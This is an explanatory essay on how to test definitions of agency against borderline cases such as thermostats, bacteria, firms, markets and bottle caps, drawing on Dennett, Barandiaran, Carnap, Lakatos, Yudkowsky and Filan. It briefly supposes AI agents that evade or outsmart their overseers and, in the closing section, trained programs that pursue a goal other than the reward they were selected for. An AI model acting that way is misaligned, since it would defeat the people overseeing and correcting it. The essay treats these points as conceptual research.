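# Testing definitions of agency on borderline cases

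## What is agency, and why test a definition on borderline cases?

Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and an agent is a system that has this capacity. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, use roughly this wording to summarize how biologists, philosophers and complex-systems researchers use the term. People agree that a person is an agent and a pebble is not, but thermostats, bacteria, business firms and computer programs are harder to classify. A borderline case is a system like these, which competent judges hesitate to classify even when they know the facts about it.

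Markets are among the hardest borderline cases. Suppose a government caps the price of a good. The price stops moving, as intended, but shortages appear, queues form, quality drops, and some buyers make side payments to get served. Instead of paying a higher price, people wait, take risks or use personal connections. In *Is the Invisible Hand an Agent?*, Gunnar Zarncke (2026) uses this case to ask whether something is pushing back. (The invisible hand is Adam Smith's metaphor for how self-interested trading can produce an orderly result that no trader planned.) Each buyer and seller acts for local reasons and nobody directs the whole, yet from outside their combined behavior looks like a response to the cap. Zarncke admits to having no confident answer, and nobody could have one without first saying what an agent is.

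### Four conditions

One widely used answer comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009). They reviewed the definitions then current in artificial intelligence and robotics and found that most use words such as "action", "perception" and "goal", which need defining as much as "agent" does. They start by describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in a particular environment. They draw three conditions from this description and add a requirement of adaptation in their full definition. Abel and colleagues list adaptation separately, so their account has four conditions. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own action, has a goal or norm, and adapts its behaviour to that goal or norm.

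A gas in a container has no boundary of its own, because only the container holds it together. Barandiaran and colleagues require a boundary that does not depend on an observer. A table, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every boundary depended on an observer in this way, the observer's own boundary would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it makes and repairs its own membrane. But holding together is not enough for agency. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, proposes defining an entity mathematically as a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Soap bubbles meet this definition, as Biehl points out, but they are not agents.

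Being the source of one's own action turns out to be surprisingly hard to pin down. A cell that takes in water by passive osmosis has a boundary and does nothing. It is tempting to say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence do no better: except for a split second at the start, someone who dives into the sea and someone who falls off the cliff undergo almost the same physics. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for the asymmetry elsewhere. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its environment, and Q the set of conditions that govern how the two affect each other. Then

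dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

and so far neither side has any priority. The asymmetry enters with a further equation, which holds only for some interval of time:

Δp = H(S), where p is one of the conditions in Q.

The system alters one of the conditions of the interaction by changing its own state, and the environment typically does nothing comparable. The diver's leg muscles change the diver's state, which turns standing on rock into free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often has a choice about what to treat as a condition and what as an ordinary variable, so one cannot identify the agents in a system from the equations alone.

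A patient with a Parkinson's tremor has a boundary and is the source of the movement, but no goal or norm of the patient's governs it. A system with a norm can fail to meet it, as when a bacterium fails to find food, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. A system's need can also be met without the system acting. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's need, but the mother does the acting.

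A bacterium that swims toward a nutrient meets every condition for agency. It makes its own membrane, drives its own movement, needs the food to survive, and keeps itself supplied by changing how its flagella rotate. That change is adaptive in the strict sense of Barandiaran and colleagues, who call a change adaptive if it helps maintain the processes that make up the system. Abel and colleagues use a weaker definition, in which a system is adaptive to the extent that its inputs influence its outputs.

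The difference between the two versions matters for machines. Abel and colleagues use a thermostat as their running example. One can draw a boundary around the device, name the set temperature as its goal, and observe that it switches the heating in response to what it senses. On the stricter version, the goal belongs to whoever turned the dial, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that systems which only satisfy norms imposed from outside should not serve as models of agency. Whether the thermostat meets the four conditions therefore depends on who is allowed to supply the goal.

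Almost anything can be described as having a goal. Abel and colleagues observe that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. A rock can be said to have the goal of rolling down the hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A definition of agency based on goals therefore needs a way to distinguish useful descriptions from empty ones.

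### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached this problem from the perspective of an observer who has to predict what a system will do next. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies for making such predictions, which he called stances. The choice among them depends on the prediction problem the observer faces.

The physical stance is the right strategy for predicting how a stone slides down a slope. The observer applies the laws of motion to the stone's mass, the angle and the friction, and gets a precise answer. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's position for readers interested in AI safety, uses this example. An observer who knows what a thermostat is for, and assumes that it works, can predict without any physics that it will turn the boiler off at the set temperature. This is the design stance. It fails when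 the device breaks, and the observer then has to go back to the physics.

Neither strategy works in practice for a chess-playing computer. According to Dennett, the best programs were already too complex by 1971 for even their own designers to predict from the design. The remaining option is to treat the machine as a rational opponent. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes this approach, called the intentional stance. The observer decides to treat the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. A chess player typically has very many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen worth considering, so assuming rationality rules out most moves even when it doesn't single one out. The method is fallible because it assumes that the program is well designed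 and in working order, and a program with a blind spot will sometimes play a move that no rational opponent would.

The obvious objection to the intentional stance is that one can take it toward anything. Dennett raised this objection himself, using the example of a lectern in a lecture room. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can predict that it will stay put, and it does. The same method works for a stone. Dennett replies that the prediction tells us nothing new, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Attributing goals to the chess computer, however, is useful because no other practicable method predicts its moves.

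The thermostat falls awkwardly between the two. Saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer predicts its behavior correctly, but an engineer who understands the switch loses nothing by dropping this way of talking. Dennett adds that the "belief" is hardly about heat at all, since the same control mechanism, attached to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If the device gains more ways of sensing the room and more ways of acting on it, it becomes harder to reuse for a different job. Dennett sees no "magic moment" in the progression from a simple thermostat to a system that really represents the world around it. Jonathan Bennett, a sympathetic critic, looked for the difference in a kind of unity. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different cues. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett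 doubts that a purely physiological description would show what all these episodes have in common, as a description of the animal's goal does.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* interprets Dennett as denying that there is any observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. Dennett's own position is more guarded. He holds that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it predicts a system's behavior is an objective matter. He was also writing about belief and desire, so using his criterion to define agency is a further step, though a short one that many writers on AI have taken.

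### Too narrow and too loose

A definition of agency is too narrow if it excludes things that are agents, and too loose if it includes things that are not. The usual conception in the philosophy of action explains agency through intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports a standing objection that some beings seem to show genuine agency although they cannot act on intentions. If the swimming bacterium is one of them, the conception is too narrow. Defining an agent as whatever brings about a change would be too loose, because a hailstone that cracks a windscreen would count as an agent.

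Correcting one fault can cause the other, since a condition added to exclude the hailstone may also exclude the bacterium. People and pebbles are little help in finding the right balance, because almost any reasonably careful definition classifies them correctly. The market is a harder case, and Zarncke proposes it as a stress test. On this view, a concept of agency is probably too narrow if it cannot handle the invisible hand, and probably too loose if it counts it as an agent too readily.

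Zarncke does not claim that the market is an agent, and so cannot fault a definition just for including or excluding it. Borderline cases have no agreed answer, but we can examine why a definition includes or excludes them. Someone who excludes the market because it has no headquarters must explain why a headquarters matters. Responding to events, as prices do, is too broad a reason to include the market, because the weather would then count as an agent too.

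Agency can be treated as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes it as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. A sponge larva, which swims toward light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef, has a low degree of agency, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A grain of sand tossed about by the current is a different kind of thing, even if its path resembles the larva's. If this is right, we should expect to hesitate over borderline cases, because the word "agent" divides a continuum at a point that nobody has fixed. Definitions still need testing, because someone has to say what it takes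 to have a goal to a low degree, and a careless answer would imply that the grain of sand has one too.

### Why the verdict matters

An official who caps a price, or an engineer who blocks one route to an unwanted result, relies on a prediction of what will happen next. A wall will stop a sliding stone, but a system that steers toward an outcome may get there by another route. Zarncke therefore thinks that when the stakes are high, one should know whether something could be an agent, because "it could try to evade or outsmart you". Dennett made much the same point about chess, where a player can refuse to take the intentional stance toward the computer but will then be checkmated. Biehl notes that regions of space without humans or other agents in them are usually far less dangerous.

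The question matters in practice for AI systems, because people build them to act without supervision. A driverless car has to avoid a collision in a fraction of a second, with no time to consult anyone, and Chai and Railton point out that this kind of autonomy reduces human control and oversight. Zarncke, who runs a German nonprofit for AI alignment research, is working on a method to find the agents inside a complex system without assuming where they are. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Gunnar Zarncke*, one aim is to let regulators detect agents without relying on the designers' word. Such a tool could do harm by missing an agent or by reporting one that is not there. The label "agent" may tell an overseer less about what to expect than the warning suggests, because the queue and the side payment undo the price cap whether or not anything intends them to.

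Agency in this sense is separate from moral responsibility. We don't blame a bacterium for what it does, even if it counts as an agent, and Hornsby (1998) observes in *Action* that the law of negligence holds people responsible for effects they did not bring about by anything they intentionally did or failed to do. Agency does not require consciousness either. Dennett's chess player can attribute the goal of checkmate to the computer without having a view on whether the computer experiences anything. Commercial law uses "agent" in a different sense, for a person with authority to act for someone else, the principal, as an estate agent sells a house for its owner. That is a relation between two parties rather than a capacity to steer outcomes.

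## How is a definition of agency tested, and what can be done when it fails?

"Agent" means different things to a lawyer, a biologist and a programmer, so anyone testing a definition has to start by asking what it is for. A biologist who calls a bacterium an agent wants to explain how it stays alive, while an engineer who asks whether a program is an agent wants to know what it will do when conditions change. *A Phylogeny of Agents*, an essay on how different sciences model agents, suggests that each field's notion of an agent suits what its researchers had to predict. Two researchers who disagree about what an agent is may therefore each have a good definition for their own work.

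A full test takes six steps:

1. State what the definition is for.
2. Fix the reference frame: decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to follow, which goals to admit and which changes in behavior to count.
3. Sort the test cases into clear agents, clear non-agents and borderline cases.
4. Apply the definition to each case, and note which condition decides the verdict.
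5. Compare the verdicts with the sorting, and note whether each mismatch shows the definition to be too narrow or too loose.
6. Respond to each mismatch, by changing the definition or by defending the verdict.

A tester has to sort cases into clear and borderline ones before applying the definition. Otherwise, when the definition gives the wrong answer about a clear case, the tester will be tempted to reclassify that case as borderline.

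A wrong verdict on a clear case refutes a definition of agency. We are more certain that a stone is not an agent than we are of any theory of agency, so we should reject a theory that implies a stone is one. Whether a thermostat is an agent is an open question, so a definition isn't mistaken just because it counts a thermostat as one. The verdict is still informative because it shows which condition the thermostat meets, and we can then check what else meets it. If a thermostat is an agent because it corrects departures from a set level, then so is the float valve in a toilet cistern. Applying the condition to more cases may eventually give a wrong verdict on a clear one, which would refute the definition.

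### The standard cases

People who work on AI safety already use lists of test cases. The wiki page *Comparison of terms related to agency* has a long list that includes a bottle cap, a thermostat, a plant, a chess program and natural selection. Seven cases are enough to expose most faults, with an ordinary adult as the control. A definition that excludes an adult walking to the shop for milk fails, regardless of how it classifies the other cases.

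The stone and the bottle cap are clear non-agents. A stone on a slope ends up at the bottom from many different starting points, so a definition that requires only a regular outcome would wrongly count it as an agent. A bottle cap keeps the drink in the bottle, but that purpose belongs to the people who make and use the cap, and the cap does nothing if the drink leaks. A definition that treats serving a purpose as having one would wrongly include the cap.

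The thermostat is usually taken to include the sensor, the dial and the switch, but not the furnace or the householder. It senses the room and acts on what it senses, but a person chose its target, so it can be used to test whether a goal that comes from outside can be a system's own. The bacterium's need for food is its own, but as far as anyone knows it has no thoughts or intentions, and a biochemist can explain much of what it does. This makes it a useful case for testing whether agency requires a mind.

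A firm signs contracts, borrows money and carries on after all its founders have left, but people perform all of its acts. The case tests whether a collective can be an agent over and above its members. A market also consists of people, but it has no board, budget or procedure for making decisions. Comparing a firm with a market shows whether a definition of agency depends on such a procedure.

The frozen game-playing program learned chess or Go by playing many games, and then its developers switched the learning off. It still plays a strong move in each new position, but nothing that happens to it now will change how it plays. This case separates responding to the present situation from learning from the past, two abilities that words like "adaptive" don't distinguish. It also raises the question of whether a system's history matters to whether it is an agent, since an exact copy typed in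 by hand would play the same moves without ever having learned anything.

### Where the verdicts get their authority

People once agreed that whales were fish, so why should a definition of agency have to match what everyone now finds obvious, such as that a stone is not an agent?

Philosophers often reject a general claim because of a single counterexample, a practice known as the method of cases. The textbook example is the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a justified true belief about the time, but most people would say that this person does not know the time. Nearly everyone in the field gave up the definition because of cases like this, which are named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier.

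Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, thinks epistemologists may have given up the definition of knowledge as justified true belief too quickly. Moral philosophers don't reject utilitarianism at once when they meet an unwelcome case, and Weatherson sees no good reason for epistemologists to be stricter. Intuitions are also hard to check. Galileo's contemporaries could test the telescope by pointing it at a distant mountain and then going to look at the mountain, but there is no comparable way to test a sense of what counts as knowledge. And some intuitions are wrong, as when people judge that two things together are more probable than one of them alone.

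Weatherson judges a theory by four criteria: it should have few counterexamples, have no unacceptable theoretical consequences, pick out something theoretically important, and be simple. Counterexamples matter more when the intuitions behind them are strong, and bizarre cases matter little. A theory that does worse than its rivals on counterexamples can still be the best overall, especially if its defenders can explain why the mistaken intuition is so tempting.

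One of Weatherson's examples bears on the thermostat. Gilbert Ryle held that scratching one's head is neither voluntary nor involuntary, since nobody would call it either. Paul Grice answered that we call an action voluntary only when there is some reason to bring the matter up, and that a remark can be pointless and true. Perhaps we are reluctant to say that a thermostat pursues a temperature because the remark would be pointless, since everyone already knows what the device will do. If so, our reluctance is weak evidence that it isn't an agent. Our judgment that a stone isn't an agent is more secure. A theory could in principle be so successful that we should give up even that judgment, but no definition of agency has come close to that much success.

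In reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls developed for moral philosophy, we can revise either a principle or a judgment that conflicts with it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, we begin with considered judgments, the ones we make when we are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain. We then look for principles that would explain these judgments, and where the two conflict we make revisions until they agree. Keeping the principle and giving up the judgment is called biting the bullet.

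Rawls thought we could discard judgments we make with hesitation. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude every borderline case, because borderline cases are the ones we hesitate over. Joseph Raz objected that we will probably give up a judgment we have little confidence in later, but that this is no reason to exclude it at the start. His objection seems right for agency, because many definitions get the clear cases right, and our weak judgments about bacteria and firms are much of what we have left to choose between them.

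Rawls also wanted us to consider any other theories that bear on the question, which for agency might include evolutionary biology or control engineering. Norman Daniels added that such theories must have support independent of the judgments they are used to defend. Suppose someone's only reason for believing that metabolism separates agents from machines is that bacteria seem to be agents and thermostats don't. Citing metabolism then gives those two judgments no further support.

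The judgments that go into the process can be general as well as particular. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want, repeatedly place five general requirements on any account of goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behavior aims at an outcome. First, the account must restrict what can count as a goal, because every behavior fits some goal. Second, it must let us explain a system by its goals, and these explanations should improve more on mechanical ones as the system becomes more goal-directed. Third, a more goal-directed system should adapt better to changed surroundings. Fourth, it should take account of more distant consequences. Fifth, a system should need only a minimal ability to reach its goal to count as goal-directed, since a poor chess player can be trying to win as much as a good one, but efficiency should rise with goal-directedness.

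Some of these requirements are better supported than others. The demand for foresight comes mainly from writers on AI risk, who worry about systems with long-term plans. Neuroscientists who contrast goal-directed behavior with habit require flexibility but are not especially concerned with how far ahead an animal looks. The quantilizer, a proposed AI system that picks at random from the best few percent of its options instead of taking the best one, casts doubt on the link with efficiency. It would be less efficient by design but would still pursue its goal.

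Researchers also disagree about how to look for a definition. Collecting what researchers already believe about goals should yield a definition they recognize. Someone who mainly wants to know whether the arguments about AI risk are sound could instead look for a definition that makes those arguments work, and conclude that the arguments fail if no such definition exists.

Rudolf Carnap's theory of explication accommodates both aims. Explication means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, lists four criteria for a good replacement, all of them matters of degree. *Similarity* means that the new concept can do the intended work of the old one. *Exactness* means that its rules of use are clear. *Fruitfulness* means that it helps people state laws or connects with successful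 theories. *Simplicity* is used to choose between candidates that do equally well on the other three. The new concept can still differ considerably from the old one. Carnap's example is the decision to stop classifying whales as fish, which broke with common usage but was useful to biologists.

Brun (2016) describes explication as re-engineering a concept to advance theory, and gives an example from mineralogy. "Harder than" is vague in ordinary speech, so mineralogists, following Friedrich Mohs, define it by whether one mineral scratches another, which anyone can check. Agency has no comparable test yet, and its fruitfulness is disputed. An essay in Quanta Magazine (2026) discusses whether agency can be a productive idea in biology. Its author thinks the idea captures something special about living things, but worries that it could derail the study of life's mechanisms.

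Carnap held that a vague concept has no uniquely correct replacement, and that several replacements can coexist for different purposes. On this view, a verdict on a borderline case is more or less useful for some purpose, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is true apart from any such purpose. Peter Strawson objected that this only changes the subject. People who wonder whether a firm is really an agent will not be satisfied with a new meaning for "agent". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the looseness of ordinary language and disappear when we state them exactly. This reply is persuasive for some of what people want to know about firms. For example, whether a firm will keep to a policy after its directors resign is an exact question that we can answer. But a replacement must still be similar enough to the original concept. Otherwise, anyone could settle whether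 a market is an agent by defining an agent as whatever has prices.

### Responding to a failure

The usual response to a counterexample is to revise the definition. Barandiaran and colleagues did this when they found that a gliding bird was a counterexample to the idea that an agent supplies its own energy. Their new condition, that an agent changes how it interacts with its surroundings, counts the bird as an agent and also explains what the bird is doing.

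Other revisions achieve nothing except the removal of the counterexample. Imre Lakatos gave the classic account of them in *Proofs and Refutations* (1963), a dialogue between a teacher and a class about solids with flat faces. The class is discussing Euler's formula, which relates the number of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F):

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so the formula "corners − edges + faces" gives 2. The teacher begins a proof by imagining the solid as a hollow rubber skin, cutting out one face and stretching the rest flat. A pupil then proposes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which doubles every count, so the formula gives 4.

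One pupil wants to abandon the formula. Another, Delta, says the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron. Delta defines a polyhedron as a surface rather than a solid, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other. A classmate then joins two tetrahedra along an edge. They form a single surface, but the formula gives 3 instead of 2. Lakatos calls Delta's tactic monster-barring.

A better way to make the repair is to find out why the proof failed. Its first step is to cut out one face and stretch the rest flat, which is impossible with the hollow cube. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that the formula turned out to identify a worthwhile class, the polyhedra that can be continuously deformed into a sphere. Mathematicians have reasons to care about that class even if they don't want to save Euler's formula.

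Suppose a definition of agency counts a thermostat as an agent, and its author adds the words "and is alive" to exclude it. Without a further reason this is monster-barring, and it also excludes firms. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude the thermostat too, but they give a reason, which is that its goal comes from outside. Readers can disagree with that reason or apply it to cases that nobody had in mind when it was proposed.

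The author of the definition can also accept the counterintuitive result. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) cites work by the philosopher Luciano Floridi as an example of an account that would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent. Anyone who accepts this needs to explain why most people resist it. One possible explanation is Grice's point that a true remark can sound wrong because it is pointless.

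Allowing degrees of agency makes the choice less stark. *Extended Creativity* (2025), a study of creative work with AI, uses a scheme by the sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer. Its lowest level, causal agency, is the capacity to produce effects. Contingent agency adds the ability to respond to context and choose among alternatives, and intentional agency adds purpose or reflection. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer hope to avoid both reserving agency for humans and treating all agency as the same. But if any effect is enough for the lowest level, a stone that breaks a window has causal agency, and the definition is still too loose. Levels are more helpful in showing where people mean different things by "agency". *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also ranks agency by level, and notes that discussions of morality and free will usually assume level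 four. A philosopher with that level in mind and a biologist thinking of bacteria could disagree only about the word.

Sometimes a concept gives conflicting verdicts because it is really two concepts. Carnap found this with confirmation, the relation between a hypothesis H and the evidence E for it. "E confirms H" can mean that H is probable given E, or that E makes H more probable than it was before:

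P(H | E) > some fixed threshold

P(H | E) > P(H)

A positive test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1 to 10 percent confirms the disease in the sense of making it more probable, but not in the sense of putting its probability above a threshold, if the threshold is one half. Carl Hempel showed that some natural-sounding principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. The paradox goes away when we separate the principles about raising a probability from those about putting it above a threshold.

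Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, propose splitting the concept of agency, partly because broad formal definitions can admit thermostats and even soap bubbles. They reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present probably means only organisms. They call AI systems "agentic" if they give the impression of autonomous, goal-directed behavior, and tools "non-agentic" if they do not. A bacterium is then agential and a chatbot agentic, so one definition no longer has to cover both. But whether a system gives that impression depends on the observer, and a firm has no obvious place in the scheme, since it is neither an organism nor an AI system and is hardly a simple tool.

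Finally, the author can restrict what the definition is for. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) defines "functional agency" for AI systems only. Among other things, the system must generate actions toward an objective and adapt them when its model of outcomes changes. The paper acknowledges that AI researchers require much less for agency than people do when they discuss human agency. The objection that functional agency omits intention therefore misses the definition's purpose. But the restriction also means that nobody can infer from a program's functional agency that it has the other properties we associate with human agents.

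### Does the verdict depend on the frame?

Abel and colleagues argue that a system can be judged an agent or not only relative to a reference frame, so a tester has to specify one. Drawing on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, they examine the four conditions for agency (a boundary, being the source of one's action, a goal, and adaptation). They find that each requires someone to make a choice before the facts can determine whether a system meets it.

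The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is the easiest to see. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network and the random numbers it uses, or around only the last few layers. Moving the boundary can change quantities such as the best available policy (the rule by which the program chooses its actions), not just the labels.

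To decide whether a system is the source of its action, we need a causal model, and someone has to choose the model's variables. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who developed a method for finding agents in causal models, state that its results are relative to that choice. Two modellers of the same situation can reasonably choose different variables, and one can find an agent where the other finds none.

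A definition that relies on goals needs a rule for choosing among them, because any behavior fits some goal. The rule can favor simple goals, goals that assume as little as possible beyond the behavior, or, as Dennett does, goals that are useful for prediction. A definition that relies on adaptation must specify which changes count. The frozen game-playing program adapts if it only has to change its move when the position changes, but not if it has to change how it responds to the same position. Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that we should ask what.

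Abel and colleagues treat agency as the combination of the last three conditions, given a boundary. They argue that if each condition depends on a prior choice, so does the verdict on agency. They offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. The argument doesn't show that opposite verdicts are always available. They claim only that some situations allow two plausible choices of causal variables with opposite results, and their claim about adaptation covers only "many" systems. A verdict may always require a frame, even where only one frame is sensible.

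Abel and colleagues' example of a broken thermostat shows how much depends on the choices. The thermostat's sensor and switch still work, but its dial has no effect and it always aims for 20 degrees. They use the example only for the condition about goals, but we can test it against all four conditions.

Suppose we draw the boundary around the unit on the wall, with the dial as its input and the target temperature as its output. Suppose also that we admit only goals the user has set and count only changes in the target as adaptation. The user turns the dial to 17, but the target stays at 20. The unit doesn't adapt and doesn't pursue the one goal that would count, so it is not an agent.

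We now draw the boundary around the unit and the furnace together, with the room temperature as the input and heat as the output. We admit any goal that helps to predict what happens, and count any change in the heat as an adjustment. When someone opens a window in January, the furnace burns for longer and the room returns to 20 degrees. The system produces the heat itself, adjusts it to the circumstances, and has the goal of keeping the room at 20, so it is as much of an agent as a working thermostat with its furnace. But if we again admit only goals that the user has set, the system has no goal and no longer counts as an agent.

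Kagan and colleagues object that this approach makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system, so that agency could no longer be an objective feature of anything. They don't think that behavior can settle the matter either, since the best poker player at the table may lose through bad luck. Their proposal is to look at how a system processes information. In a Class I system the output is the input, scaled and with some noise added, so anyone who knows the scaling can work back from one to the other. A Class II system has a memory and puts its input through a fixed transformation T, which may destroy information. In a Class III system the transformation itself changes in response to the system's own output. If I is the input, R the output and ε the noise, then

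R(t) = T(t)[I(t)] + ε(t)

T(t+1) = G(T(t), R(t))

where G is the rule by which T changes. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not enough.

This test also requires a frame. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, but engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control. By the paper's definitions, a thermostat that switches at a threshold should be in Class II, because nobody can work out the exact temperature of a room from the fact that the heating is on. The thermostat in their simulation is in Class I because an outside signal flips its switch at regular intervals, whatever the input is. Neither class qualifies for agency, so the choice between them matters little.

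The line between Class II and Class III matters more, and it also depends on whether the modeller chooses to count T as part of the system's memory or part of its rule. If T counts as memory, any Class III system has a memory and a fixed rule, because the rule G that updates T never changes. This is how Kagan and colleagues describe Class II. Abel and colleagues made the same point about adaptation.

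Stating the frame answers part of the objection. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but that doesn't make speed a matter of opinion. Similarly, once we fix a frame, whether the broken thermostat meets the conditions is a matter of fact. Two people who disagree can check by turning the dial or opening a window, and they will see the same result whichever frame they prefer.

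The comparison with speed is imperfect because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a rule for converting verdicts about agency. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave open how to make it, though they mention predictive power as a possible guide. If the choice were arbitrary, anyone could get rid of an unwelcome verdict by changing the frame, and Delta's tactic would always succeed.

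The choice of boundary is usually less free than that. A bacterium's behavior is harder to predict if the boundary cuts through its middle than if it follows the membrane. This makes the regress of observers that worried Barandiaran and colleagues somewhat less of a problem, because although an observer may pick the membrane as the boundary, the cell's own chemistry makes it a good choice.

The purpose of the definition further narrows the choice of frame. A householder who wants the room at 17 degrees has to consider the furnace as well as the unit on the wall, because turning the dial will do nothing and the heating will make up for an open window. If two frames suit the purpose equally well but give opposite verdicts, the tester should report both.

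## Which definitions let in too much?

When a definition of agency is too loose, the problem is usually in one clause, and testing the definition on a stone or a bottle cap helps to find it. Results are a natural place to start, since we expect an agent to bring about outcomes that would be unlikely without it.

### Steering toward outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed a way to put a number on this. The proposal appears in Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) and its sequel, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). List everything that could have happened and rank it by how much the system prefers it. If N is the number of possible outcomes, and k is the number that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, then the system's optimization power in bits is

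log₂(N / k)

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and the system achieves the second best. Two outcomes are at least that good, so the score is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. Each further bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so at 20 bits the fraction is about one in a million. Some outcomes are more likely than others, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a probability. If p is the probability of doing at least this well by default, the score is −log₂ p.

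The calculation needs a preference ordering but doesn't specify whose preferences to use. A coin tossed 30 times produces one of 2³⁰ possible strings of heads and tails, so it scores 30 bits relative to a preference for exactly the string it produced. A stone that rolls to the lowest of 64 equal patches of hillside scores 6 bits relative to a preference for low ground. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether the principle of least action, a law of physics, would count as infinitely intelligent, since moving bodies follow a path with a smaller value of a certain quantity than any path the commenter could think of.

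Yudkowsky saw the problem and added a condition. Mentioning preferences must shorten our description of what happens, and there must be no better description that leaves them out. This excludes the string of coin tosses, because stating a preference for the string takes as long as stating the string. It also excludes a coin that always lands heads, because we can say that it does so without mentioning preferences. But the verdict then depends on what helps an observer predict, and no longer only on the size of the target.

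The score is also a poor measure of a system's capability. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. The AI would score about one bit, even if it vaporized the coin and then searched the universe to make sure the coin was gone.

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, wanted a definition that would help engineers detect a problem before running a program in the world. An engineer might use reinforcement learning to select a program that earns high reward, and the selected program might itself optimize for some other measure that matched the reward only during training. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Filan considers a type of definition, including Yudkowsky's, on which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random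 instead.

A bottle cap meets this definition, an example Filan credits to Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. Suppose an open bottle in a backpack still has its water at the end of the day one time in 16, and a capped bottle always does. The cap scores −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits for keeping the water in. But the cap is only a rigid object, made by someone who wanted the water to stay in. The definition goes wrong by comparing the outcome with what would happen without the system. Anything that makes a difference to an outcome passes that comparison, even a rock that happens to block a stream, whether or not it would do anything else if the outcome were in danger.

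Filan concedes that Yudkowsky's extra condition excludes the bottle cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of it than one in terms of optimizing. But he worries that the condition could also exclude a system that falls short of its goal in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code. Such a system should surely still count as an optimizer.

Filan's second case, the liver, is harder to describe simply. Without a working liver Filan would die and earn nothing, so the liver makes Filan's bank balance far higher than it would otherwise be. It is also hard to think of anything the liver could do differently that would raise the balance much further. Yet it seems absurd to say that the liver is optimizing a bank balance. Evolution explains the connection better, because livers evolved by helping animals have more offspring, and staying alive also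 happens to help with earning money.

One reader suggested crediting a system only with its more direct effects. The liver affects the bank account by way of health, so it would count as a health optimizer. The same reader saw that this rule needs a limit. If we always prefer the more direct effect, the liver optimizes for exactly the chemical changes it makes, and anything optimizes for its own effects in that sense. Another reader proposed that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and connect the sensing to the acting. This excludes the cap, which senses nothing, and the liver as an optimizer of money, because the liver responds to blood and not to the bank balance. It would include a thermostat connected to a furnace.

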